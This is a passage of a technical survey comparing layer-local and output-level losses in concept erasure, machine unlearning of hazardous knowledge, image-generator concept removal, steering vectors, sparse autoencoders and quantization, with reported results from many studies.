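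### Does sequential fitting help in practice?

*LEACE* argues that erasers fitted independently on the clean model "may fail to fully erase the target concept". The toy example shows this can happen, but *LEACE* doesn't report a run with independent fits, so its results can't show how much refitting helps.

The gain may also depend on the erasers' position. In the part-of-speech experiment, they act on each block's input just after normalization. The residual stream bypasses that point, so it still carries the concept from the original embeddings. A later block without its own eraser could therefore receive the concept even if no layer had reconstructed it. For the same reason, the class differences at later blocks may stay closer to those in the clean network, which would make independent fits work better than in the toy example.

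Experiments show that a concept erased at a single layer can return in later layers. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase a galaxy's spatial extent after the first of 12 blocks in a frozen network. This reduced the variance in spatial extent that a linear probe could explain from 90.3% to zero. Right after the attention step in block 2, a new probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited network.

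Zhang and colleagues made this recovery easier by fitting the eraser to activations averaged over all of a galaxy's tokens. This did not guarantee erasure from individual tokens, which are what attention reads. The recovery was also incomplete. At the end of the network, a linear probe for redshift (a proxy for the galaxy's distance) explained 86.5% of the variance, down from 91.8%. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it only to 90.8%.

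In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found the toy example's mechanism in DINOv2, a vision model. They used LEACE at layer 9 to hide whether a bird's background was land or water. A refitted linear probe then scored 0.59 at that layer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The class means matched but the covariances did not, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. However, they were training the network with the eraser in place, so training could have strengthened the nonlinear code, which can't happen in a frozen network.

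Recovery makes experiments at single layers hard to interpret. When *LEACE* erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time, it found little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. It concluded that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated there. But Elazar and colleagues had found that when part of speech was removed at any of BERT's first seven layers, probes could still recover it later, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 points below normal. An early erasure may look harmless because later layers undo it.

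*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) studied an interference term that appears when developers merge two fine-tuned models. By the output, the term grew back to 94% of its original size after erasure at layer 14, and to 84% after erasure at layer 20. It also returned in its original direction, so an eraser fitted to the clean network could still remove it. Refitting the eraser matters only when the concept returns in a new direction, and probes refitted at each layer can't show whether it does. One could find out by applying the clean network's erasers to the recovered activations and probing again.

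In image generators, the prompt can also reintroduce the concept after an edited layer, because every cross-attention layer takes the prompt as input. *CASteer* (2025), which removes concepts by steering these layers, found that steering any single layer had a negligible effect. Steering only the last 36 layers was much less effective at removing the cartoon dog Snoopy than steering all of them.

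### Could one thorough erasure be enough?

If an eraser made an activation statistically independent of the concept, no later layer could recover the concept from that activation alone, however nonlinear the layer was. Repeated linear erasure takes less computation than achieving full independence, but a block can still compute the concept from the nonlinear traces left behind and use it before the next eraser acts. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) therefore treats a model's accuracy after erasure as an upper bound on its accuracy without the concept.

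*MANCE* (2026) targets differences in spread as well as in means. It first applies LEACE, then computes the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices and deletes the two directions in which they differ most. In the toy example, this would delete the second coordinate at layer 1, so the concept would not reappear at layer 2, but everything else that coordinate encoded would also be lost.

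Matching the covariances without deleting directions is harder. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes a quadratic version of LEACE that applies a different map to each class. Because the map depends on the label, the edit can add information about the class as well as remove it.

More general methods try to match the classes' whole distributions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) does this with a projection and finds that the concept gets steadily harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that earlier nonlinear methods give limited guarantees, and proposes an encoder and decoder with stronger guarantees. *LEACE* conjectures that fully hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier is intractable without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

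It is also hard to tell whether a nonlinear erasure has worked. In one test in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), small neural networks trained to recover the concept did no better than chance, but a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, was right about 80% of the time. After a further processing step, the neural networks did about as well, so the information had still been there and the first networks had failed to learn it.

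## Is knowledge removed better by a loss at one layer or at the output?

LEACE hides one labelled concept by editing activations. Unlearning changes the weights so that a model loses a whole body of knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. It usually needs a forget set of text about the unwanted knowledge and a retain set of text that the model should handle as before. The loss on the forget set can measure either the activations at an inner layer or the model's final predictions.

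### RMU: a loss at an inner layer

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, on which guessing scores 25%. It also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to minimize

‖h_ℓ(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h_ℓ(x_r) − h⁰_ℓ(x_r)‖²

averaged over forget texts x_f and retain texts x_r. Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ in the model during training, and h⁰_ℓ is the same activation in the original model. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction with no negative entries, as *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) specifies. The number c sets the length of the target, and α sets how strongly the loss holds other activations in place.

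RMU computes its loss at layer ℓ and updates only the feed-forward weights of layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. In Zephyr-7B, the loss is at layer 7 and the updates are at layers 5 to 7. The gradient reaches all three layers at once, so RMU fits them jointly, although its loss does not depend on anything after layer 7. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the target layer and the trained layers as separate settings.

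The first release, called CUT, used a meaningful direction, computed by subtracting the activation for an expert prompt from the activation for a matching novice prompt, such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism". Further tests showed that CUT worked by making activations longer, whatever their direction, so RMU uses a random one. Normalization may explain this. When an activation is very long in the direction u, later blocks receive mostly u after rescaling, and little of what earlier layers computed about the text. The length needed varies widely between models, with c set to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for Yi-34B. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that scales the target to the length of the original activation.

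CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity questions, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, RMU performs equally well. Two of the older methods in the comparison put their loss at the output, and both did worse. LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, left biology accuracy at 59.5% and lowered MMLU accuracy to 45.2%. SCRUB, which pushes predictions on the text to be forgotten away from the original model's, lowered biology accuracy to 45.2% and MMLU accuracy to 53.7%. But SCRUB tends to fail without most of the relevant training examples, and this test supplied only related documents.

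RMU can also damage knowledge close to its target. Using it to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B reduced accuracy on MMLU's law questions from 56.7% to 27.8%, but also reduced accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model should have kept, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics did less harm to econometrics, where accuracy fell from 45.6% to 41.2%.

### Gradient ascent and NPO: a loss at the output

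Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. It minimizes the average of

log π(y|x)

over the forget set, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x. This loss has no lower limit, so training never runs out of ways to reduce it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that utility soon drops to zero and the model produces gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, minimizes the average of

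(2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

where π₀ is the original model's probability for the same text and β is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight for each example:

w = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

The weight starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once a text's probability is 1% of its original value, so texts the model has already forgotten almost stop affecting training. As β approaches 0, the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

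To estimate how much this slows the collapse, let s = log(π/π₀) and suppose that training lowers s at a rate equal to the weight. Gradient ascent then gives s = −t after time t. With NPO, the rate is close to 2e^(βs) once π is small, so s ≈ −(1/β) log(2βt). At t = 1,000 and β = 1, gradient ascent has lowered s by 1,000 and NPO by only about 7.6. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar contrast between linear and logarithmic growth for logistic regression.

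They tested both losses on TOFU, a dataset of questions about 200 invented authors, by making Llama-2-7B-chat forget some of them. Forgetting succeeded if a statistical test could not distinguish the edited model from one never trained on those authors. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with a loss on the retain set passed while preserving most of the model's utility. When it had to forget 1%, gradient ascent reached its best score after six steps, then declined sharply.

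These were early results on an older model, and later work has moved to variants such as SimNPO, which needs no reference model and adjusts for text length. Gradient ascent and NPO usually update every weight in the network, as full fine-tuning does.

### What each loss costs in utility

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, November 2026) compares both kinds of loss on newer models. It tests gradient ascent, gradient difference (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set), a method that acts on inner representations, and the paper's own method, LOCUS. Utility is the share of the original model's score kept across several general benchmarks.

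| Method | Qwen3-8B, WMDP % | Qwen3-8B, utility % | Gemma-3-4B, WMDP % | Gemma-3-4B, utility % | Phi-4-mini, WMDP % | Phi-4-mini, utility % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 62.1 | 100 | 58.7 | 100 | 56.7 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8 | 87.4 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 41.3 | 88.1 |
| Gradient difference | 41.3 | 91.2 | 41.9 | 90.5 | 41.8 | 91.4 |
| Representation-level | 42.9 | 94.0 | 43.3 | 93.2 | 43.7 | 93.7 |
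| LOCUS | 38.9 | 95.8 | 39.9 | 95.1 | 40.7 | 95.5 |

The representation-level method preserved more utility than the two methods with an output loss, but it also removed less knowledge. Switching from gradient ascent to gradient difference has a similar effect on utility and forgetting, although both have their loss at the output. The inner loss might have produced a weaker edit, so the table doesn't show that it preserves more utility at equal forgetting.

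LOCUS did better on both measures than the representation-level method. It first swaps activations between hazardous prompts and harmless ones on the same topic, to find the modules with the largest effect on the model's answers. It then computes the directions Q that distinguish the two kinds of prompt there, leaving out directions that general abilities use, and shrinks the weights along them:

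W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ)

Finally, LOCUS takes gradient steps on a forgetting loss, changing only selected weights and avoiding directions that would, to first order, hurt performance on the retain set. It thus combines a closed-form edit inside the network with further training, and its choice of location depends on the output.

Editing more weights brought diminishing returns. On Qwen3-8B, editing 1% of the weights instead of 0.1% lowered WMDP accuracy from 53.7% to 41.2%, with 96.1% of utility left. Editing 5% lowered accuracy only to 38.8%, and utility fell to 91.8%. The table gives 95.8% utility at almost the same WMDP accuracy, so the two experiments probably used different settings.

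*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a similar benefit from restricting the direction of updates. Its null-space method removed more of the hazardous knowledge from Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B than RMU did, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy. How an update avoids changing the knowledge a model should keep may therefore matter as much as where the forgetting loss is applied.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

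Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion start from noise and remove it in steps. Cross-attention layers bring the prompt into each step. They multiply the prompt's embeddings by a key matrix, which affects where things appear, and a value matrix, which affects what they look like.

Unified concept editing (UCE) rewrites these matrices without gradient descent. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, give the typical objective for edits of this kind as

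‖(W + Δ)(C_E − C_T)‖² + λ‖ΔC_P‖²

The columns of C_E are embeddings of the concept to erase, C_T holds those of its replacement, and C_P those of concepts to preserve. Writing D for C_E − C_T and setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = −WDDᵀ(DDᵀ + λC_PC_Pᵀ)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's formula with D as the keys and −WD as the residual. MEMIT's keys change when earlier layers change, but every cross-attention layer here receives the same prompt embeddings, so independent, sequential and joint fits would all give the same solution for this objective. UCE is local because its loss doesn't measure the image.

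ESD instead applies its loss at the output of a denoising step. It fine-tunes the model so that its noise predictions for the concept's name move away from the concept. In Wei and colleagues' tests, erasing a concept took 197 minutes with ESD and 42 seconds with UCE.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured the damage to concepts that the edits didn't target. They erased objects such as cats and artists such as Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion, then prompted it for images of the erased concept, of synonyms, and of similar concepts such as tigers or Cézanne. An image classifier judged whether each image showed the concept in its prompt. A good edit scores low in the first two rows for each group and high in the third.

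| Recognized in the images | Unedited % | ESD % | UCE % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects: erased concept | 86.5 | 24.5 | 41.8 |
| Objects: synonyms | 90.2 | 50.5 | 68.3 |
| Objects: similar concepts | 85.0 | 65.9 | 82.7 |
| Artists: erased concept | 72.3 | 15.1 | 21.1 |
| Artists: paraphrases | 80.7 | 61.9 | 52.2 |
| Artists: similar concepts | 69.0 | 40.3 | 61.0 |

For objects, UCE preserved similar concepts far better than ESD but also erased less, so the strength of the edit could explain the difference. That explanation works less well for artists, where ESD erased the named artist only slightly more thoroughly but damaged similar artists much more. On linked pairs such as sun and moon, UCE was better at both erasing and preserving. Recognition of synonyms was 31.4% with UCE and 41.3% with ESD, and recognition of the untargeted concept was 86.1% with UCE and 70.6% with ESD.

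Wei and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to UCE. They removed nudity and violence, then generated images from ordinary captions. UCE scored better than ESD on FID, which measures distance from a reference set of images (38.60 against 45.22; lower is better). But UCE's images matched their captions less well than ESD's and differed more from the original model's.

Wei and colleagues' own method, HOSE, keeps a closed-form edit but sets different limits for different layers. At each layer, it finds the directions in which the embeddings of preserved concepts vary, and allows edits only where that variation is below a threshold. The thresholds are 5% of the largest variation for early layers, 6% for the middle layer and 20% for most later layers. Early layers have stricter limits because, following the first-order rule, an early error has more layers in which to grow. When Wei and colleagues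 added the same amount of noise at different depths, early noise changed the final result more. They tuned the thresholds by looking at the generated images, so information about downstream effects enters the method through the thresholds.

The benefit of varying the threshold seems modest:

| Threshold | Exposed body parts detected | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early-layer value everywhere | 178 | 31.26 |
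| Late-layer value everywhere | 54 | 40.28 |
| Different value for each of three groups | 116 | 34.87 |

The mixed version removed exactly as much as the average of the two uniform versions, and its FID was 0.9 better than their average of 35.77. Two other rows in the same ablation exactly match the figures for UCE and SPEED, another editing method. These rows may not be simplified versions of HOSE, so they add little evidence about its components.

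### Removed, or only blocked?

A model can stop giving an answer because the knowledge is gone or because something blocks its use. An output loss can't tell these apart. Suppose layer 1 recalls a fact by multiplying its input by w₁ = 2, and layer 2 expresses it by multiplying the result by w₂ = 0.5, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Gradient descent on ½(w₁w₂)² changes the weights at the rates

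dw₁/dt = −w₁w₂² and dw₂/dt = −w₁²w₂

Both w₁² and w₂² then fall at the same rate, 2w₁²w₂², so the difference between them stays at 3.75. Training ends with w₂ = 0 and w₁ = √3.75 ≈ 1.94. The output is zero, but layer 1 still retrieves the fact at 97% of its original strength. If layer 2 also expresses other facts, further training on those could restore w₂, and the model would output this fact again.

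A loss on layer 1's output would drive w₁ to zero instead. But this is an advantage only if layer 1 stores the fact. If a later layer stored it, the same loss would cut off that layer's input and leave its weights unchanged.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) kept the loss at the output and varied which weights it could change. They trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give wrong answers about which sport certain athletes play. In one version, they trained feed-forward layers where the athlete's sport first becomes easy to read from the activations. In others, they trained the same number of weights in components chosen for their effect on the output, as measured by causal tracing, the technique behind ROME.

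After further training on some of the original facts, models recovered up to 63% of the others when causal tracing was used to choose which components to edit, but only about 20% when the edit was in the lookup layers. The lookup edits were also the only ones that carried over well to multiple-choice questions. With most other choices of components, a linear classifier could still identify the true sport from early layers, much as in the toy example. The recovery result comes from a single task, because in the others models recovered the facts too easily or hardly at all, wherever the edit was made.

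Later work questioned whether localization helps. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by Lee and colleagues from 2025 that success at unlearning doesn't depend on changing the weights that localization methods select. But nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so the methods may select the wrong weights. To avoid this problem, Boglioni and colleagues trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then measured how well the size and direction of each weight's change identified the weights that held the details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

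For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored only 0.515, even though it suppressed the answers almost as well as an "oracle" that could change only the right weights. The oracle scored 0.915, which is unsurprising given that restriction. The results after ordinary further training on other people's details are more informative. Models edited with AlphaEdit or with MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose modules, revealed many of the forgotten addresses again. The SimNPO model revealed fewer, and the oracle model revealed the fewest. The AlphaEdit model had also forgotten the least before this training, which explains part of its poor result.

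SimNPO and the oracle both use losses at the output, so the difference between them can't come from where the loss is applied. They use different forgetting objectives, and they resisted recovery equally well for phone and driver's license numbers. The oracle's advantage may be smaller in ordinary models, where knowledge can spread over many more weights.

An inner loss doesn't guarantee removal either. *The WMDP Benchmark* found that linear classifiers could barely extract hazardous knowledge from a model after unlearning, but says that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because RMU changes only three layers. Fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored performance after the first release of the method, though the model may have learned some of the material again from that text. The tests by Guo and colleagues and by Boglioni and colleagues are better evidence of hidden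 knowledge, because the further training left out the tested facts.

Wei and colleagues tested image models with prompts built to bring erased content back. With one set of prompts, they found harmful content in 44.4% of images from the unedited model, 36.4% after ESD and 13.6% after UCE. But a detector found more exposed body parts after UCE (73) than after ESD (46), so neither scope was clearly safer. Wei and colleagues suggest that edits to the key and value matrices suppress guidance from the text but leave visual representations that can still reconstruct the content.

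LOCUS, which uses causal tests to choose where to edit and changes both representations and weights, consistently slowed the return of hazardous knowledge during further training, but sufficiently strong training partly restored the capability. WMDP accuracy was still around 40% after unlearning, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the knowledge was never removed.

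## What do experiments show that change only how the fit is made?

A clean comparison of two fits would vary only either the scope of the loss function or the order of fitting. It would keep the layers, adjustable parameters and data the same. It would also compare the edits at equal strength, for example at the same drop in utility, because a stronger edit can look like a better-fitted one.

Few studies of deliberate edits from 2025 and 2026 change only how the fit is made. *LinEAS* changes the targets along with the fit, and BLUE, from Li and colleagues, also changes which layers it edits. The three closest comparisons are between independent and sequential fits, and the effects were small. Refitting after each layer lowered toxicity by less than 0.1 percentage points for Linear-AcT and brought no general improvement for TopoSteer. In model editing, Liu and colleagues gained about one point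 by coordinating the layers. The chess edits by Poupart and colleagues come nearest to testing a joint fit with an unchanged loss, but the strength of those edits also changed. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for concept erasure.

### Averaged and trained vectors in image generators

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) compared sequential and joint fits of steering vectors of the same form. They tried to reproduce the improvements that reinforcement learning had made to image and video generators, for instance at rendering text, by adding fixed vectors to the block outputs of the original generators.

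The sequential fit goes through the blocks in order. At each block, it averages the difference between the tuned model's output and the output of the original model with the earlier vectors already in place. The tuned model's activations are fixed targets, so this fit avoids the weakness of Linear-AcT, whose targets change with the earlier edits. The joint fit trains all the vectors together by gradient descent to make the original model's final output match the tuned model's at each denoising step.

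The table shows how much of the improvement in reward each fit recovered on test prompts, for six of the eight models:

| Generator and what training improved | Sequential averages % | Joint fit to the output % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SD3.5-M, human preference | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| SD3.5-M, rendering text | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| SD3.5-M, composing objects | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev, human preference | 64.7 | 90.0 |
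| Wan2.1 (video), human preference | 59.3 | 111.9 |
| Wan2.2 (video), visual reasoning | 60.8 | 89.8 |

On SD3.5-M with the preference reward, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Stretching them to the length of the trained vectors raised their gain from 0.952 to 1.231 points, compared with 1.416 for the trained vectors, so length accounts for about 60% of the original difference.

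For text rendering, the averaged vectors had the wrong direction. The part of the trained vectors perpendicular to the averaged ones produced 96% of the gain alone. In a shorter run that started from the averaged vectors, the trained vectors ended with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to them, so the perpendicular part was only about a quarter of their length. The averaged vectors apparently captured a large change in activations that has little effect on spelling, and lacked most of a smaller change that matters much more.

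The two fits also used different amounts of data, with 256 prompts for the averages and up to 10,000 for the training. This probably matters little for text rendering, where training on 256 prompts kept the full gain, although that training still used about 10,000 generated images. The bigger problem is that the joint fit changes both the scope of the loss and the order of fitting. Training the vectors together on block activations, or one block at a time on the final output, would show which change produced the gain.

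Two edits of similar length can point in very different directions, so matching their lengths doesn't guarantee that they have the same effect. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), manually computed and learned vectors at the same layers had similar lengths, but their average cosine similarity was between −0.03 and −0.05.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, found a way to make a joint fit without gradient descent. They approximate each layer by its Jacobian A_k, so that a deviation δ_k from the target activation develops as

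δ_{k+1} = A_kδ_k + u_k

where u_k is the push that steering adds. They then choose all the pushes together to minimize the sum over layers of

δ_kᵀQ_kδ_k + u_kᵀR_ku_k

The matrices Q_k and R_k set the penalties for missing the target and for pushing. For a linear system, a calculation that runs from the last layer back to the first solves this problem exactly. It takes later layers into account when choosing an early push. The method outperformed other steering methods, but it also measures each activation as the model runs and adjusts the push accordingly. Running the same feedback rule with pushes that ignore later layers would isolate the benefit of planning ahead.

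### Sparse autoencoders: rebuild the activation or preserve the output

Cleaner comparisons are common in work that replaces part of a network with an approximation. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds a layer's activation a from a small number of features:

c = ReLU(W_e a + b_e)

â = Dᵀc + b_d

The vector c holds the strength of each feature, and each row of D is the direction that one feature adds. There are far more features than coordinates in a, but a penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero for any given token. Researchers use these features to interpret what a network computes.

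The usual loss is local and rewards only an accurate copy of the activation:

‖a − â‖² + φ‖c‖₁

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put â in place of a, ran the rest of the frozen network, and compared its predictions ŷ with the original predictions y:

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖c‖₁

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Since a few features can't rebuild an activation perfectly, some error remains under either loss. The local loss favours features that account for a lot of variation in the activation, even if later layers don't use them, while the end-to-end loss favours features that affect the predictions.

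Braun and colleagues trained both kinds on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with the same architecture and the same text. With equal numbers of active features, the end-to-end version raised the model's prediction loss by less than 45% as much as the local version did. Giving the local version twice the data or a larger set of features didn't noticeably help it. Three autoencoders with similar effects on the prediction loss show the difference in another way:

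| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

This is good evidence that the scope of the loss matters. The order of fitting can't be the cause, because there is only one layer to fit.

The end-to-end version's predictions were close to the original ones, but its activations at later layers were much further from the originals than the local version's. The network was therefore computing similar outputs in a different way. To address this, Braun and colleagues tried a third loss, which adds the squared error at every later layer. This made the later activations about as accurate as the local version's and kept the advantage in prediction loss.

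End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. Karvonen (2025) showed in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that most of this extra work is unnecessary. Karvonen trained autoencoders with the local loss and added the end-to-end loss only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5 to 10% of a typical training run. Karvonen rescaled the end-to-end loss at every step so that both losses counted equally.

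The short fine-tune removed 20 to 50% of the increase in prediction loss that remained after local training. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training when the autoencoder could use 40, 80 or 160 features per token, and it took about half the time. With only 20 features, it did worse and was still improving when training ended. At 160 features, local training alone was already about as good as full end-to-end training. This fits the explanation above, because an autoencoder that can use more features leaves less error for the two losses to measure differently.

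Karvonen also added small trainable adapters, some of which captured about 60% of the fine-tune's benefit. Combining them with the fine-tune added very little, so the adapters and the fine-tune seem to correct the same simple error. A local fit may therefore be mostly right and need only a small global correction.

### Quantization: whether to correct inherited errors

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, so a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Layer-wise methods quantize one weight matrix W at a time. Writing X for its original inputs and X̂ for the inputs it receives once earlier layers have lost precision, they look for a quantized matrix Q that minimizes

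‖WX̂ − QX̂‖²

This is a sequential fit with a moving target. WX̂ already contains the errors of the earlier layers, so a perfect fit would reproduce those errors. Arai and Ichikawa's *Quantization Error Propagation* (2025), or QEP, takes the target from the original network instead:

‖WX − QX̂‖²

If we ignore rounding and set the derivative to zero, the best matrix is

Q = WXX̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹ = W + W(X − X̂)X̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹

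The last term corrects the inherited error. QEP multiplies it by a strength α between 0 and 1, then rounds the result.

Suppose two layers each multiply by 1, and rounding turns the first weight into 1.1. Without a correction, the second layer's target weight stays at 1 and the output is 1.1. With a full correction, the target becomes 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 and the output is 1. But the second weight also needs rounding. If rounding lowers it by 0.1, the output is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 without the correction and 0.89 with it. The correction makes the result much worse because it removes only one of two rounding errors that would have nearly cancelled.

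Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, uses such an example to refute a published guarantee that QEP never increases the output error. The correction still helps on average in this example, reducing the mean squared error from 0.0221 to 0.0121 if rounding is equally likely to raise or lower the second weight by 0.1. Guo proves a similar result for linear networks of any depth when the rounding errors are random and average to zero. In one such network, with rounding noise of 1% per layer, the error after 64 layers is about 0.89 without correction and stays near 0.01 with it. The proof doesn't extend to ReLU networks, where the correction can increase even the average error.

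By Guo's count, QEP lowered perplexity in all 40 published comparisons at 3 and 4 bits, which cover four quantization methods and five models. At 2 bits, it helped in 13 of 20. In the other seven, perplexity was above 1,000 with or without QEP, so those models were unusable.

| Model and precision | No correction | Half strength | Full strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, 3 bits | 10.88 | 7.90 | 8.17 |
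| Llama-3-8B, 4 bits | 8.26 | 8.03 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 bits | 12.64 | 12.32 | – |

QEP's developers reported the 3-bit perplexities, and Guo reported the 4-bit ones using a simpler rounding method. The rows therefore show only roughly how the benefit grows as precision falls. *OneComp* (2026) also found that correcting inherited errors recovered much of the accuracy that plain layer-wise quantization lost on Llama-3-8B.

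QEP's developers attribute the worse result at full strength to overfitting. Guo found signs of this in individual matrices of two small models. With ordinary rounding to the nearest value, a half-strength correction didn't increase any matrix's error on the text used for fitting, but it increased the error on other text for up to 12 of the 48 matrices in Pythia-160M. According to *LoaQ* (2025), these corrections also ignore the errors that residual connections carry past each matrix.

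### Does a wider loss choose better corrections?

Guo also ran a test that comes close to changing only the scope of the loss. It compared three rules for choosing a correction strength of 0, ½ or 1 for each group of matrices in two 8-billion-parameter models. The local rule used the strength with the smallest error at that group's output. The network rule used the one with the lowest loss for the whole model, and the gradient rule used a first-order estimate of that loss. For all three rules, Guo fitted the corrections to 2,048 tokens and chose strengths on another 4,096.

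| Model and test text | No correction | Local rule | Network rule | Gradient rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 12.64 | 12.12 | 11.97 | 11.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, novel | 12.88 | 12.67 | 12.61 | 12.58 |
| Llama-3-8B, Wikipedia | 8.26 | 8.02 | 8.08 | 8.03 |
| Llama-3-8B, novel | 5.79 | 5.59 | 5.77 | 5.69 |

The wider losses gave lower perplexity on Qwen and higher perplexity on Llama. A follow-up on Llama shows what went wrong. The table gives the network rule's loss per token minus the local rule's, so a negative number favours the network rule:

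| Text | 4,096 tokens for choosing | 32,768 tokens for choosing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text used for choosing | −0.0210 | −0.0087 |
| New Wikipedia text | +0.0069 | +0.0025 |
| Novel | +0.075 | +0.030 |

The network rule did better on the text it used for choosing and worse on all other text. Both differences shrank with more text. A likely explanation is that the whole model's loss varies a lot between short samples, so the rule partly picks strengths that suit only its sample. Guo didn't establish the cause, and using fresh text for every decision didn't solve the problem. The experiment is narrow, since the corrections themselves came from local fits and each rule chose one group at a time, but it shows that a wider loss doesn't always generalize better.

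Other methods use a wider loss to compute the quantized weights themselves. *GuidedQuant* (2025) keeps the layer-wise fit but multiplies each output error by the gradient of the final loss, so that errors count according to their estimated effect on the prediction:

Σ (∂ℓ/∂Z_ij)² (Z_ij − Ẑ_ij)²

where ℓ is the final loss, and Z and Ẑ are the layer's outputs before and after quantization. *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives all its choices from a more detailed estimate of the effect on predictions. This estimate tracked the actual change in the model's output better than local error did, but it needed extra time and memory.

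Two methods go further and tune the whole network end to end. *Joint Post-Training Quantization of Vision Transformers with Learned Prompt-Guided Data Generation* (2026) trains the weights of all layers together to match both the original predictions and the original output of every block, much like the third loss of Braun and colleagues. For a small vision transformer, this takes 24,000 steps, or about an hour on one GPU. *Cross-Layer Error Compensation and Finite-Sample Feature-Statistics Matching for Extreme Low-Bit Quantization* (2026) also keeps every layer adjustable, so information from later layers can change earlier ones, which QEP doesn't allow. Both methods differ from layer-wise quantization in more than the fit, so we can't tell from their results how much joint fitting contributes.

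### What carries over to deliberate edits

For sparse autoencoders and quantization, unlike most edits, the original network supplies the correct activation at every layer and the correct prediction for any text. If the local error were zero everywhere, the output would be exactly right, so local and global losses differ only in which errors they leave. The choice between them therefore matters more with 20 features, which leave more error, than with 160.

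An edit has to build its targets from examples, and those targets can be wrong. Even if rude prompts produced exactly the average activation of polite ones, the reply might still be rude. A loss at the output could therefore help edits more than it helps compression. It could also do more harm, because many different internal changes can give the right output on a few dozen sentences. Karvonen's short fine-tune used 25 million tokens, whereas LinEAS used 32 sentences of each kind. Meral and colleagues could get as many correct outputs as they needed from the tuned generator, which is unusual for an edit.

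Fixed targets help in quantization, so the most direct lesson for steering is to try them in Linear-AcT. Guo's example suggests also trying partial corrections, although steering errors may be less random than rounding errors and so less likely to cancel out.

A local fit followed by a short global one also seems worth trying on edits. Meral and colleagues started their joint fit from the sequential averages, but starting from zero worked almost as well, with gains of 1.34 against 1.36 points for human preference and 0.317 against 0.324 for text rendering. The two starting points still led to quite different text-rendering vectors, with a cosine similarity of only 0.33.

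Karvonen's results were mixed on tasks that use autoencoder features to change a model. After the global fine-tune, ReLU autoencoders were better at changing one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. But scores fell on a test that removes features to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation.

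## Do local fits explain the reported failures to generalize?

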